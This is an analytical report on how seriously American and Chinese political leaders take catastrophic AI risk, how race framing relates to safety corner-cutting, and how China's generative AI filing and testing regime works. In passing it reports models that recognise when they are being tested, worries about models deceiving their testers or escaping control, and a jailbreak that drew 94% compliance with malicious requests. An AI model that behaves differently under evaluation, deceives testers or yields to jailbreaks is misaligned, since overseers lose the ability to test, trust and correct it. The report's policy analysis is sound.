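# How seriously political leaders take catastrophic AI risk, and whether racing to win leads to weaker safety

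## What counts as taking catastrophic AI risk seriously, and what a race posture is

Since 2023 the governments of the United States, China and Britain have treated artificial intelligence (AI) both as a possible source of disaster and as a technology in which their own country should be strong. Their concern about disaster centres on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Unlike software made for a single job, the systems described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then write text, generate images, produce computer code or operate a computer. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can afford to, and the best-funded of them are American or Chinese.

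### Catastrophic risk and the evidence for it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass deaths or lasting loss of human control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that is doing harm. A catastrophe could result either from misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, or from an AI system acting against its makers' intentions.

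Bengio and colleagues give the fullest official account of the evidence. World leaders asked for their series of reports at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers. (The list of nominating countries printed in the report includes China and Britain. It does not include the United States.)

Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already misuse general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. It is hard to assess how much of an obstacle getting and handling the materials still is. Evidence on loss of control comes mostly from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Bengio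 and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities to escape control, though they were improving at working autonomously, and more of them could tell a test from real use.

That judgement rests on work published before December 2025 and has quickly become dated. By September 2026, LaCasse (2026) was reporting in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, after a series of cyber incidents, lawmakers of both parties were floating proposals amid concern that developers were losing control of frontier models.

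The word *catastrophic* can cover very different kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used thresholds such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer, see the panel's answers and revise their own. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The financial threshold is much easier to reach, and a single very large cyberattack might be enough, so the result does not mean that the panel expected mass death from 18 different causes.

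### The claim that allied states would govern AI more safely

Nobody can observe how a government will handle an AI system that does not exist yet, but outsiders can study elite attention, which is how far people in power and their advisers notice a risk, name it and act on it. Some large policy proposals already depend on a guess about how governments will handle future AI. They hold that computing power, the specialised chips on which companies train and run frontier models, should stay with the United States and its allies because those countries would govern AI more safely than China would.

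Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that develops the Claude models, argues that democracies lead in chips and that tighter export controls could help turn this into a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier models. With Chinese rivals that far behind, it says, companies would feel less pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would worry less about losing their position because of safety rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that if the US and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and explores a joint project of the US government, its allies and Western AI companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. It also suggests that the states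 controlling the chip supply could withhold chips from any country that sets itself up as an unregulated "compute haven".

Anthropic supports its case with figures about companies. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. These are large differences between companies, but Bengio and colleagues describe risk management in the industry as still largely voluntary, so the figures are weak evidence of what either government would require.

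Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He is not convinced that a large American lead would produce safer outcomes, and he cites a formal race model in which extra competitors do not always increase the danger. He also warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety.

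Much of this disagreement depends on what the leading country does with its time. A lead of a year or two gives a government room to be careful, but a government that sees the lead itself as the goal will use that room to get further ahead. The argument for allied computing power therefore assumes that leaders in allied states care enough about catastrophe to slow down when their lead allows it. That assumption is far from obvious. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes American federal policy in 2025 as shifting toward deregulation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the controls it recommends would hold back some of its competitors. Its argument may still be right, but someone outside the company needs to test the assumption.

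### Four questions for each government

The same four questions can go to every government.

1. Does the leader name a specific catastrophic risk, or only "safety"? A warning about engineered pathogens, or about systems that escape human control, commits the speaker to something. "Safe and trustworthy AI" can cover almost anything, and in Chinese the trouble is worse, because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security".
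2. Has an office, a budget or a binding duty followed? One example would be a duty to provide pre-release access, which gives a government a model to examine before the company offers it to the public. A published strategy counts for less. Stanford HAI treats national AI strategies as signs of policy intent and warns against reading them as progress.
3. Is the message the same at home and abroad? A leader who warns of disaster at summits, and never in front of voters or party officials, may be practising diplomacy.
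4. What happened when safety and speed conflicted?

The fourth question is the most telling and usually the hardest to answer, because such conflicts are rare and often happen in private. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, signed by the United States, China and 27 other governments, illustrates how much can be learned from a text alone. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes passages from it that mention both intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control". For each signatory, that is a partial yes to the first question, but it doesn't answer the other three.

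### Cheap talk and costly signals

The reason for trusting acts over words comes from the study of bargaining between states. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, so it is weak evidence of what the speaker believes or will do. An act that gives up something of value, called a costly signal, is stronger evidence of a real priority.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) borrows an example from the political scientist James Fearon. Suppose two countries are in a crisis and one announces that it is determined to prevail. The rival learns almost nothing, because a bluffing government would say the same. The rival learns more if the government then mobilises its troops, because a bluffing government would be less willing to pay for that. Similarly, a president who holds back an AI model that companies and voters want gives stronger evidence of taking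 the risk seriously than one who only calls AI a threat to humanity.

The cost can fall at different times. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals in AI into four kinds in 2023:

- A leader *ties hands* by making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, which would be embarrassing to break.
- *Sunk costs* come at the start, as when a state pays for large testing facilities.
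- *Installment costs* arrive later and keep arriving. Keeping account of how data centres use their AI chips is one example.
- *Reducible costs* also come at the start, but the sender may earn them back over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

Leaders tie their hands through speech, so what they say can have consequences for them. The campaign group ControlAI builds on this in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, which calls a lawmaker's public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal". By February 2026, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its statement on the risk of extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anyone can verify those signatures, but signing carries little political risk for an ordinary member of parliament, whereas a prime minister who signed would immediately face questions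 about what the government planned to do.

Even an expensive signal can lose its value. Patell and Guest point out that leaders and their aims change, so a rival may learn little about the next administration from a sincere commitment by the current one. They add that a sum that looks large today could look trivial to a state that AI had made much richer. Expensive signals are also difficult to read as evidence of concern about catastrophe. Export controls cost American chipmakers sales in China, but a government that cared only about staying ahead would impose them too.

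### Race framing, race posture and actual competition

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between countries that one side will win. It is common in both American parties. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wants to outrace China in innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". It also quotes the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country behind China on AI would "fall behind everywhere".

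A race posture is race framing plus the policies that follow from it, such as removing rules to go faster. The framing can exist for years without the policies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that in 2024 an advisory commission to Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Such a recommendation remains framing until a government adopts it. The policies also differ in how they affect safety. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it sees no finish line, yet it wants the United States to stay well ahead, chiefly through controls on chips. A government could tighten those controls without dropping any of its safety rules.

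Deregulation is the part of a race posture that directly affects safety, and describing AI as a race does much to promote it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms strategically use the language of national security to bring about what it calls a "Regulation Sacrifice". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an example from 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before release. A website with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

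Whether the countries are actually competing, and for what, is a separate question that has to be settled by looking at money, chips and models. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan. It also finds no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing power, which a serious state drive for AGI would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised around $2 billion when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Anthropic, by contrast, sees a highly motivated rival and points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a state can spend heavily on an industry without aiming at superintelligence.

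The distinction affects what we should expect a policy change to achieve. Rendall and colleagues argue that striving to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom in safety practices and their regulation. Bengio and colleagues attribute the pressure to the pace of development itself, which can lead companies to put speed before risk management. If competition between companies is the main cause, a president who stopped talking about China would change little.

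### How to recognise corner-cutting

Corner-cutting means skipping, shortening or weakening a safety measure to gain speed. Showing that it happened first requires a baseline, which is something a company or government had promised or regularly done. For companies, the baseline can be a Frontier AI Safety Framework, which describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. For governments, the baseline is a law, an order or a testing agreement. There must also be a departure from the baseline and some sign that haste was the reason, such as a launch date that nobody would move.

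Most accusations will be weak at the last step. A company may drop a test because it has stopped working, a defence that is at least plausible now that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A government that never had a testing rule has not cut a corner by lacking one, although it may be negligent.

### Attempts to measure politicians' attention

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) is the largest recent study to measure political attention to AI directly. It gathered 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 and searched them in many languages for passages on AI and work. A language model, whose coding the researchers validated, then labelled whether each passage treated AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response it favoured. Attention to AI rose over the period, but speeches on AI and work still made up less than 1%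 of the total in 2026. Enablement and investment made up 55.2% of the responses, and regulation and restriction 21.8%. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, even after controlling for party family, country and year. Holding office may itself change how a politician talks, which complicates comparisons between leaders. The labels cover only jobs and workplaces, so they would not capture a speech about engineered pathogens.

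Counts of the word "AI" are an even weaker measure of how seriously leaders take catastrophic risk. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* found 1,889 mentions in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 the year before. That is about 25 per country for the year, on any subject. The institute's 2026 index also counted witnesses on AI at congressional hearings, who rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. The share from industry, which has a stake in the outcome, rose from 13% to 37%.

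*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, comes closest to counting the politicians who worry about an AI catastrophe. Its author used one AI model to search for public statements by every member of Congress and another to score how seriously each member took AGI, how much they feared for humanity, and how far China drove their views. The search found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members. Roughly 20 took AGI seriously, which doesn't necessarily mean they feared it. Seven of the 21 people on the published list worry mainly or only about losing a race to China. The author admits that the scores are noisy. One commenter, who works in politics, raised the more basic problem that a member can profess concern and then vote against every bill on the subject.

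Wasil and Durgin collected quotations by hand. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", followed a similar procedure for the United States, and favoured officials and the senior scientists who advise them. They found warnings about loss of control on both sides. Because they looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their collection shows that such views exist near the top, but not how common they are. They also note that it doesn't reveal what is said in private. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) is more systematic. It codes 44 American and Chinese documents and rates the agreement on each risk as strong, moderate or weak, but official documents record only what governments chose to publish.

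Surveys can reach opinions that politicians do not volunteer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Of the officials, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI. However, the survey covered county and town officials, and presidents do not answer such surveys. The answers are also more than three years old, a long time in this field. Even a count of positions in Congress completed in August 2026 would have missed Senator Sanders' call on 3 September for an outright ban on superintelligence, the first by a prominent American politician, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

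## What Chinese leaders have said about losing control of AI

Analysts of Chinese politics have much less to work with than analysts of American politics, who can count votes and speeches. Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the state, has spoken about AI at length only a few times. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum* on his July 2026 speech in Shanghai that, until then, the public had seen only summaries of his fullest remarks on AI. (DigiChina is a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.) So analysts compare short official texts and look for new phrases.

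### Study sessions and the double meaning of anquan

The earliest relevant text is a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, on a Politburo study session held on 31 October 2018. The Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership body, usually meets monthly to discuss policy proposals and review progress, according to Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026). Study sessions are separate from these meetings and normally last about two hours. An expert lectures the members on one subject, and Xi then gives a speech. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, introduced the sessions after he took over the party in 2002, and *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021) counts 144 of them by October 2020. Only two, in 2018 and 2025, have been about AI.

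According to an anonymous author in ChinaTalk, party staff choose the expert and revise the lecture until it fits the leader's priorities. One professor needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be three dress rehearsals. The sessions seldom produce new policy, but they settle the leader's view and communicate it to officials, who may act on it much later. In 2021, for example, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain. The published summary, or readout, has no legal force, but officials would be unwise to ignore it.

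In 2018 Xi mostly wanted more AI, and he described faster development as a way for China to gain "the initiative in global science and technology competition" (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2018). He raised risk near the end of the text, in a paragraph on public services and policing, where he asked officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, study legal and ethical problems, and ensure that AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable".

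Chinese leaders have repeated those three adjectives ever since. Translators disagree on the first, *anquan*. DigiChina translated it as "secure" in 2018, while CSET used "safety" for the same phrase in 2025. The official English version of the Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), uses "safe, secure and controllable" and omits "reliable". The Chinese version uses *anquan* nine times, variously referring to AI that people can control, the common security of all countries, and the national security arguments that Xi accuses other governments of abusing.

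*Anquan* can mean either safety or security. In English, AI safety usually means that a system does no unintended harm, and security means protection against attackers or spies. A demand for *anquan* could therefore concern a model that deceives its makers, a model that leaks state secrets or a chatbot that criticises the party. *Kekong* (可控), "controllable", is also ambiguous. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

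The slogan about safe, reliable and controllable technology can be read in more than one way. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, repeated it in an April 2025 essay, in which he also wrote that AI could reshape civilisation and the global balance of power. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, took the slogan as a hint that Chen worried about losing control of AI. That may be right, but Chen's ministry is responsible for counterintelligence and political security, so he could just as easily have meant protection against foreign spies.

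### From the United Nations to the Third Plenum, 2023 to January 2025

China's diplomats spoke of runaway AI well before Xi is known to have done so. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, the ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI.

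The Global AI Governance Initiative followed in October 2023, less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The foreign ministry published it for other governments, and Xi has since described it as his own proposal. It set out China's global position on AI, including support for an international institution within the UN framework to govern the technology. The initiative is an opening position for negotiations and imposes no duty on any Chinese company or ministry.

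The domestic commitment came in July 2024, at the Third Plenum of the party's Central Committee, the larger body of senior members from which the Politburo is drawn. Third Plenums traditionally deal with economic reform, and this one adopted a decision of about 50 pages, with 300 measures to be completed by 2029. *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, by Bit Wise, lists the decision's four mentions of AI in Chinese and English. One clause, twelve characters long in Chinese, promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The same sentence also promises to strengthen cybersecurity, and the English version translates *anquan* as "security" there and as "safety" in the AI clause. The decision deals with generative AI in a different section, on managing cyberspace and public opinion.

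Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, nevertheless called the clause the clearest sign yet that China's top leaders were concerned about AI safety and intended to act. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) also concluded that AI safety had risen quickly on the party's agenda.

This statement carries more authority inside China than any other discussed here. The day after the plenum, the party group that runs the legislature's standing committee met to study the decision. According to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), the group praised the decision as a "programmatic document" and told the legislature's staff to carry out the tasks in it. But the clause names no risk, agency or penalty. Nine months later, the ChinaTalk author could find no substantive result apart from a new Chinese AI safety institute, and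 suspected it was mainly a place to talk to foreigners.

Xi made a more specific statement that November, when he and President Biden agreed that AI should not have control over nuclear weapons. Few of the other texts describe a way AI could cause a catastrophe, as this one does. But the two countries gave up nothing by agreeing if neither had ever planned to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

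Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office. In his prepared address, Ding (2025), in *Davos 2025*, promoted globalisation and China's business climate. He discussed AI afterwards, in reply to a question from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder. Ding compared AI to a car on a motorway and said a driver who does not trust the brakes will not dare to accelerate. He added that disorderly competition between countries would result in a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore.

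In the official account, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), Ding also promised that China would not engage in "excessive international competition". He wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and cited its work on nuclear safety and biosecurity as a model. A leader of his rank was now describing the race between countries as a danger, as well as the technology. But an answer to a question at a foreign conference binds nobody, and Ding's comparison presents brakes as a way to go faster.

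### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. Xi told the members that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI write in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session that the Chinese leadership had never before described AI risks as unprecedented. Xi also asked for faster work on laws and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This was much more specific than the oversight clause of 2024, but Wagner and Zhou found that similar mechanisms were already in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a national emergency plan that the government revised in February 2025.

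The readout also gives little space to risk. CSET's English translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has about 720 words in eight paragraphs. One paragraph of about 75 words (10%) deals with risk, while four paragraphs on China's AI strength, research, industry and policy support take up 60%. None of the text is explicitly about catastrophic risk, and Xi does not mention engineered pathogens, large cyberattacks or a system that escapes its operators. Wagner and Zhou think it plausible that the session covered such dangers, but they have no confirmation.

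The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition. Helen Toner of CSET, writing for DigiChina, took the choice as a sign that the newest developments did not especially interest the Politburo. She noted that the readout has no reference to language models, agents or AGI. The ChinaTalk author was more hopeful, because Zheng has warned that past technologies caused disasters for humanity, and Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI. This author thought Xi's chosen experts were more like Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who warn of catastrophe, than the sceptic Yann LeCun.

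The evidence is too weak to support that comparison. Gao's paper appeared in 2021, so it cannot explain why the party picked him in 2018. Many senior scientists who do not expect a catastrophe would also agree that technology is a double-edged sword. Toner's inference is safer, although a lecturer's field is weak evidence of what the members asked him.

### Loss of control in Xi's speeches of 2026

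Xi used the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), on 30 January 2026, at a study session on future industries such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. In the initial readout, available in English as CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), he only asks officials to "guard against related risks". The party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published the speech months later. *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi, 2026) lists the new risks that officials should prepare for: technology out of control, breaches of ethics and abuse of data.

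The difference between the two versions shows that readouts can omit important remarks. Without the *Qiushi* text, analysts would have recorded that Xi did not mention loss of control in January. He may also have raised it at the 2018 and 2025 sessions, which are public only as summaries. Analysts can therefore identify only the first published use of a phrase, and the party chooses what to publish.

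By summer the warnings were more frequent. On 8 July, Xi addressed a joint meeting of the national science awards and China's two main academies in the Great Hall of the People. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) quotes him calling AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" and describes a change of tone, from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it already is. The speech as a whole was upbeat. In the text printed by Hubei Daily (2026), Xi calls scientific strength and the capacity to innovate an increasingly central part of a country's competitiveness.

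Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance there in person. Several Asian presidents and prime ministers and the UN secretary-general were in the audience. He asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be "always under human control". Near the end of the speech he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. According to Arcesati, this is the first time Xi is known to have used *shikong* ("loss of control") about AI in particular.

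Two experts in DigiChina's collection also noted Xi's less dramatic reference to "inherent and secondary" risks, which separates dangers inside the technology from dangers that follow from its use. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group said that safety used to come at the end of such speeches or get a dutiful mention, and that its more prominent place in this one marked a subtle but meaningful shift. Arcesati thought the word "inherent" might reflect worry about flaws in how models are built, but she could not tell whether China's leaders share the fears of the international AI safety community.

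About 160 of the roughly 1,360 words in the official English text, or 12%, concern risk of any kind, only slightly more than the tenth in April 2025. Deliberate misuse and loss of human control together get about 20 words. More than a quarter of the text covers global cooperation and help for developing countries, including a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi named the danger more clearly than in 2025 but gave it little more space, and he still did not say what a loss of control would look like.

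Xi's keynote to foreign guests creates no legal duty, but Chinese regulators and companies were also listening. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), leaves out the sentence about loss of control, probably for length, since it also leaves out nearly everything else in that closing passage. Still, the omission would be odd if Xi had included the sentence mainly to impress foreigners.

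### China's own race framing

The leaders who warn of AI risk also want China to win. In 2018 Xi wanted the country to be in the "front ranks" of AI theory and to hold the "high ground" in core technologies. In April 2025 he spoke of winning superiority in AI and asked for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software so that China would not depend on foreign suppliers. In January 2026 he called for "extraordinary measures" against "chokepoint" problems, which involve technologies that China lacks and other countries can withhold (Xi 2026, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, an English version of most of the *Qiushi* text).

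Paul Triolo of the Asia Society saw the April 2025 passage on chips as a direct response to American technology controls. He concluded in DigiChina that for Xi and the Politburo, it was "game on for AI supremacy". Three months earlier at Davos, Ding had assured foreign executives that China would avoid excessive competition, which is hard to reconcile with the message to the Politburo that China had to win. By contrast, China's messages about risk have been fairly consistent at home and abroad.

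Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argues that Beijing thinks it can beat the United States by adopting AI across its economy, and that it is not racing toward AGI. The readout supports her view, since Xi wanted AI "strongly oriented toward applications" and emphasized China's data, factories and large market. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, expects Beijing to tolerate AGI if it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms, and she cautions against assuming that the party would forbid it for fear of losing control of it.

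Whatever Xi's goal for AI is, he has not presented regulation as an obstacle to it. In January 2026 he said he wanted new industries to be both free to grow and well managed, and in Shanghai he said he wanted the "fine steed" of AI to gallop with speed and stability. Xi is framing AI as a race and backing it with heavy industrial policy. A promise to remove rules would make this the most dangerous kind of race posture, but these statements contain no such promise. It is easy to promise more rules and faster development together, but harder to keep that promise when a rule delays a Chinese model.

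Access to AI for developing countries is the other constant theme in Chinese leaders' statements since 2023. At the 2025 conference in Shanghai, the premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and listed the short supply of chips among the challenges, according to News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*. A year later, in his Shanghai speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These are the only promises in the speech with numbers, and the sentence on loss of control comes with no comparable commitment.

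### Concern, political control or diplomacy

Some analysts think the warnings are sincere and growing. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the April 2025 remarks Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date, and expected regulation to follow soon. Lu attributes the timing to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, decision makers could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem, but they are now close to the frontier. MIRI goes further and sees a consistent willingness to engage on global governance since at least 2017. However, its memo collects only encouraging statements, some of them from scientists who hold no political office, so it cannot show what is typical of the leadership. Wagner and Zhou, who know the Chinese debate well, are more cautious and say the April session put existing priorities "under a stronger spotlight".

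Others think the control that leaders fear losing is the party's own. Hu Zimo (2025), in *Xi Jinping*, an article in the advocacy magazine Bitter Winter, makes the most alarming version of this case, interpreting a Politburo session of November 2025 on internet governance as a plan to use AI to crush dissent before it surfaces. Even if Hu is right about what the state will do with AI, a government can exploit a technology and also fear it. The view has better support in the Third Plenum decision, which places generative AI under public opinion, and in Wagner and Zhou's observation that the rules in force in 2025 dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias.

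Arcesati suggests that human control means something between keeping a dangerous system in check and censorship. An essay in the party's theory journal the day before the Shanghai speech described it as preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI, which is broader than either.

Xi's remarks may also serve diplomatic aims. In Shanghai, he asked for human control over AI and then, in the same paragraph, asked countries to jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions. Schaefer describes the new organisation in Shanghai as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. Costigan, by 2026 an editor at DigiChina, thinks leaders in those countries are the intended audience.

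Analysts disagree about what Xi meant when he said in April 2025 that AI could be an international public good. Singer thought the phrase echoed the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and took it as a sign that the scientists' ideas had reached China's top leaders. The ChinaTalk author objects that the scientists had called AI *safety* a *global* public good, whereas Xi meant the benefits of AI and used the word for "international". Xi's remark came in a paragraph about developing countries, and the author suggests that a cynic could translate it as an offer of good terms to anyone who works with China. The objection is convincing, because Xi's sentence is about spreading AI and would make sense even if AI carried no catastrophic risk.

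Diplomacy explains much of the Shanghai speech, including the audience, the aid and the complaint about national security. It does not explain why Xi raised loss of control at a closed meeting about industrial policy in January 2026, or why the party then printed his words in Chinese for its own officials. Political control explains much of the vocabulary, but it doesn't easily explain a warning about technology out of control that appears beside separate warnings about ethics and data. Most likely, the leadership now recognises loss of control as a risk, though a much lower priority than growth and self-reliance, and also finds the issue useful abroad. These motives are compatible, and the party's desire to control everything important gives it further reason to fear a system that nobody controls.

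### Evidence that would separate the readings

China's policies could show why its leaders give these warnings, which more speeches of the same kind will not. If the leadership fears a catastrophe, it should begin to name specific dangers in internal instructions and domestic rules, such as help with biological weapons or models that deceive their testers. Funding for technical safety research should also grow, a sign Arcesati suggests watching. If the main worry is political, regulators will keep tightening the rules on content, and a model that passes the censors will reach the public even when it fails a test for dangerous abilities. If the warnings are mostly a bargaining tool, they should change with American chip policy and fade once Washington relaxes its controls.

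Open-source models could provide the most revealing test of how seriously Beijing takes AI risk. Anyone can download and modify them, and no government can recall them once they are public. In Shanghai, Xi encouraged open source just before he warned about risk. Schaefer points out that releasing such models becomes riskier as they grow more powerful, but that their popularity gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. If Beijing stopped a leading company from releasing a model because it had failed a safety test, it would give up influence for the sake of safety, a kind of signal that has so far been missing.

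Arcesati, in DigiChina, notes media reports that China may restrict access to some of its open models, and says it is unclear whether the motive is fear of misaligned systems or fear of losing valuable know-how. The scope of a restriction would help to distinguish the two. Blocking only foreign users would suggest that China wanted to protect know-how, while holding back the release in China too would suggest that it feared the model itself.

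## What China has built to oversee AI safety

Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to assess a new chatbot for safety and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before putting it online. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Beijing could already use this process to stop a dangerous model, but officials designed it mainly to control political content. Nearly everything they have written about loss of control over AI is non-binding advice.

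### How a public AI service gets approval

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which regulators issued in July 2023, require a filing for services that are open to the public and could shape opinion or mobilise people. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* describes two routes. A company that develops, fine-tunes or runs its own model needs a full filing, even if it only sells access to other software companies. An app that relies on somebody else's model needs a lighter registration, provided that the model already has a filing.

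For a full filing, the developer records how it labels and checks its training data, draws up a list of forbidden keywords, writes banks of test questions and runs the tests. Under *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, the 2024 version of the technical requirements, the developer can carry out the safety assessment itself or pay an outside body to do it. The developer submits the assessment report with its filing, which CAC officials then review. After launch, the developer has to update the keyword list every week. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance firm, also lists a separate security assessment for services that reach 100 million users.

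The Measures are fairly abstract, as Bit Wise notes in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, so companies look to a technical standard for detailed instructions. The current one, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. National standards of this type are formally recommendations, but regulators refer to them when they enforce the Measures, so a developer that wants approval has good reason to comply.

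Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who says lawyers have observed that many firms only register their assessments with a local CAC office and need no licence before launch. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing. The difference matters for catastrophic risk because an office that only collects paperwork cannot block a model's launch. Practice may well vary between offices and over time.

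### What the tests measure

Tech Jack Solutions also gives the test requirements. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 safety risks. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 harmless ones that it should answer. When the developer samples 300 from each of these two sets, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of the harmless ones. The 5% limit prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything, which suggests that regulators want these products to be useful.

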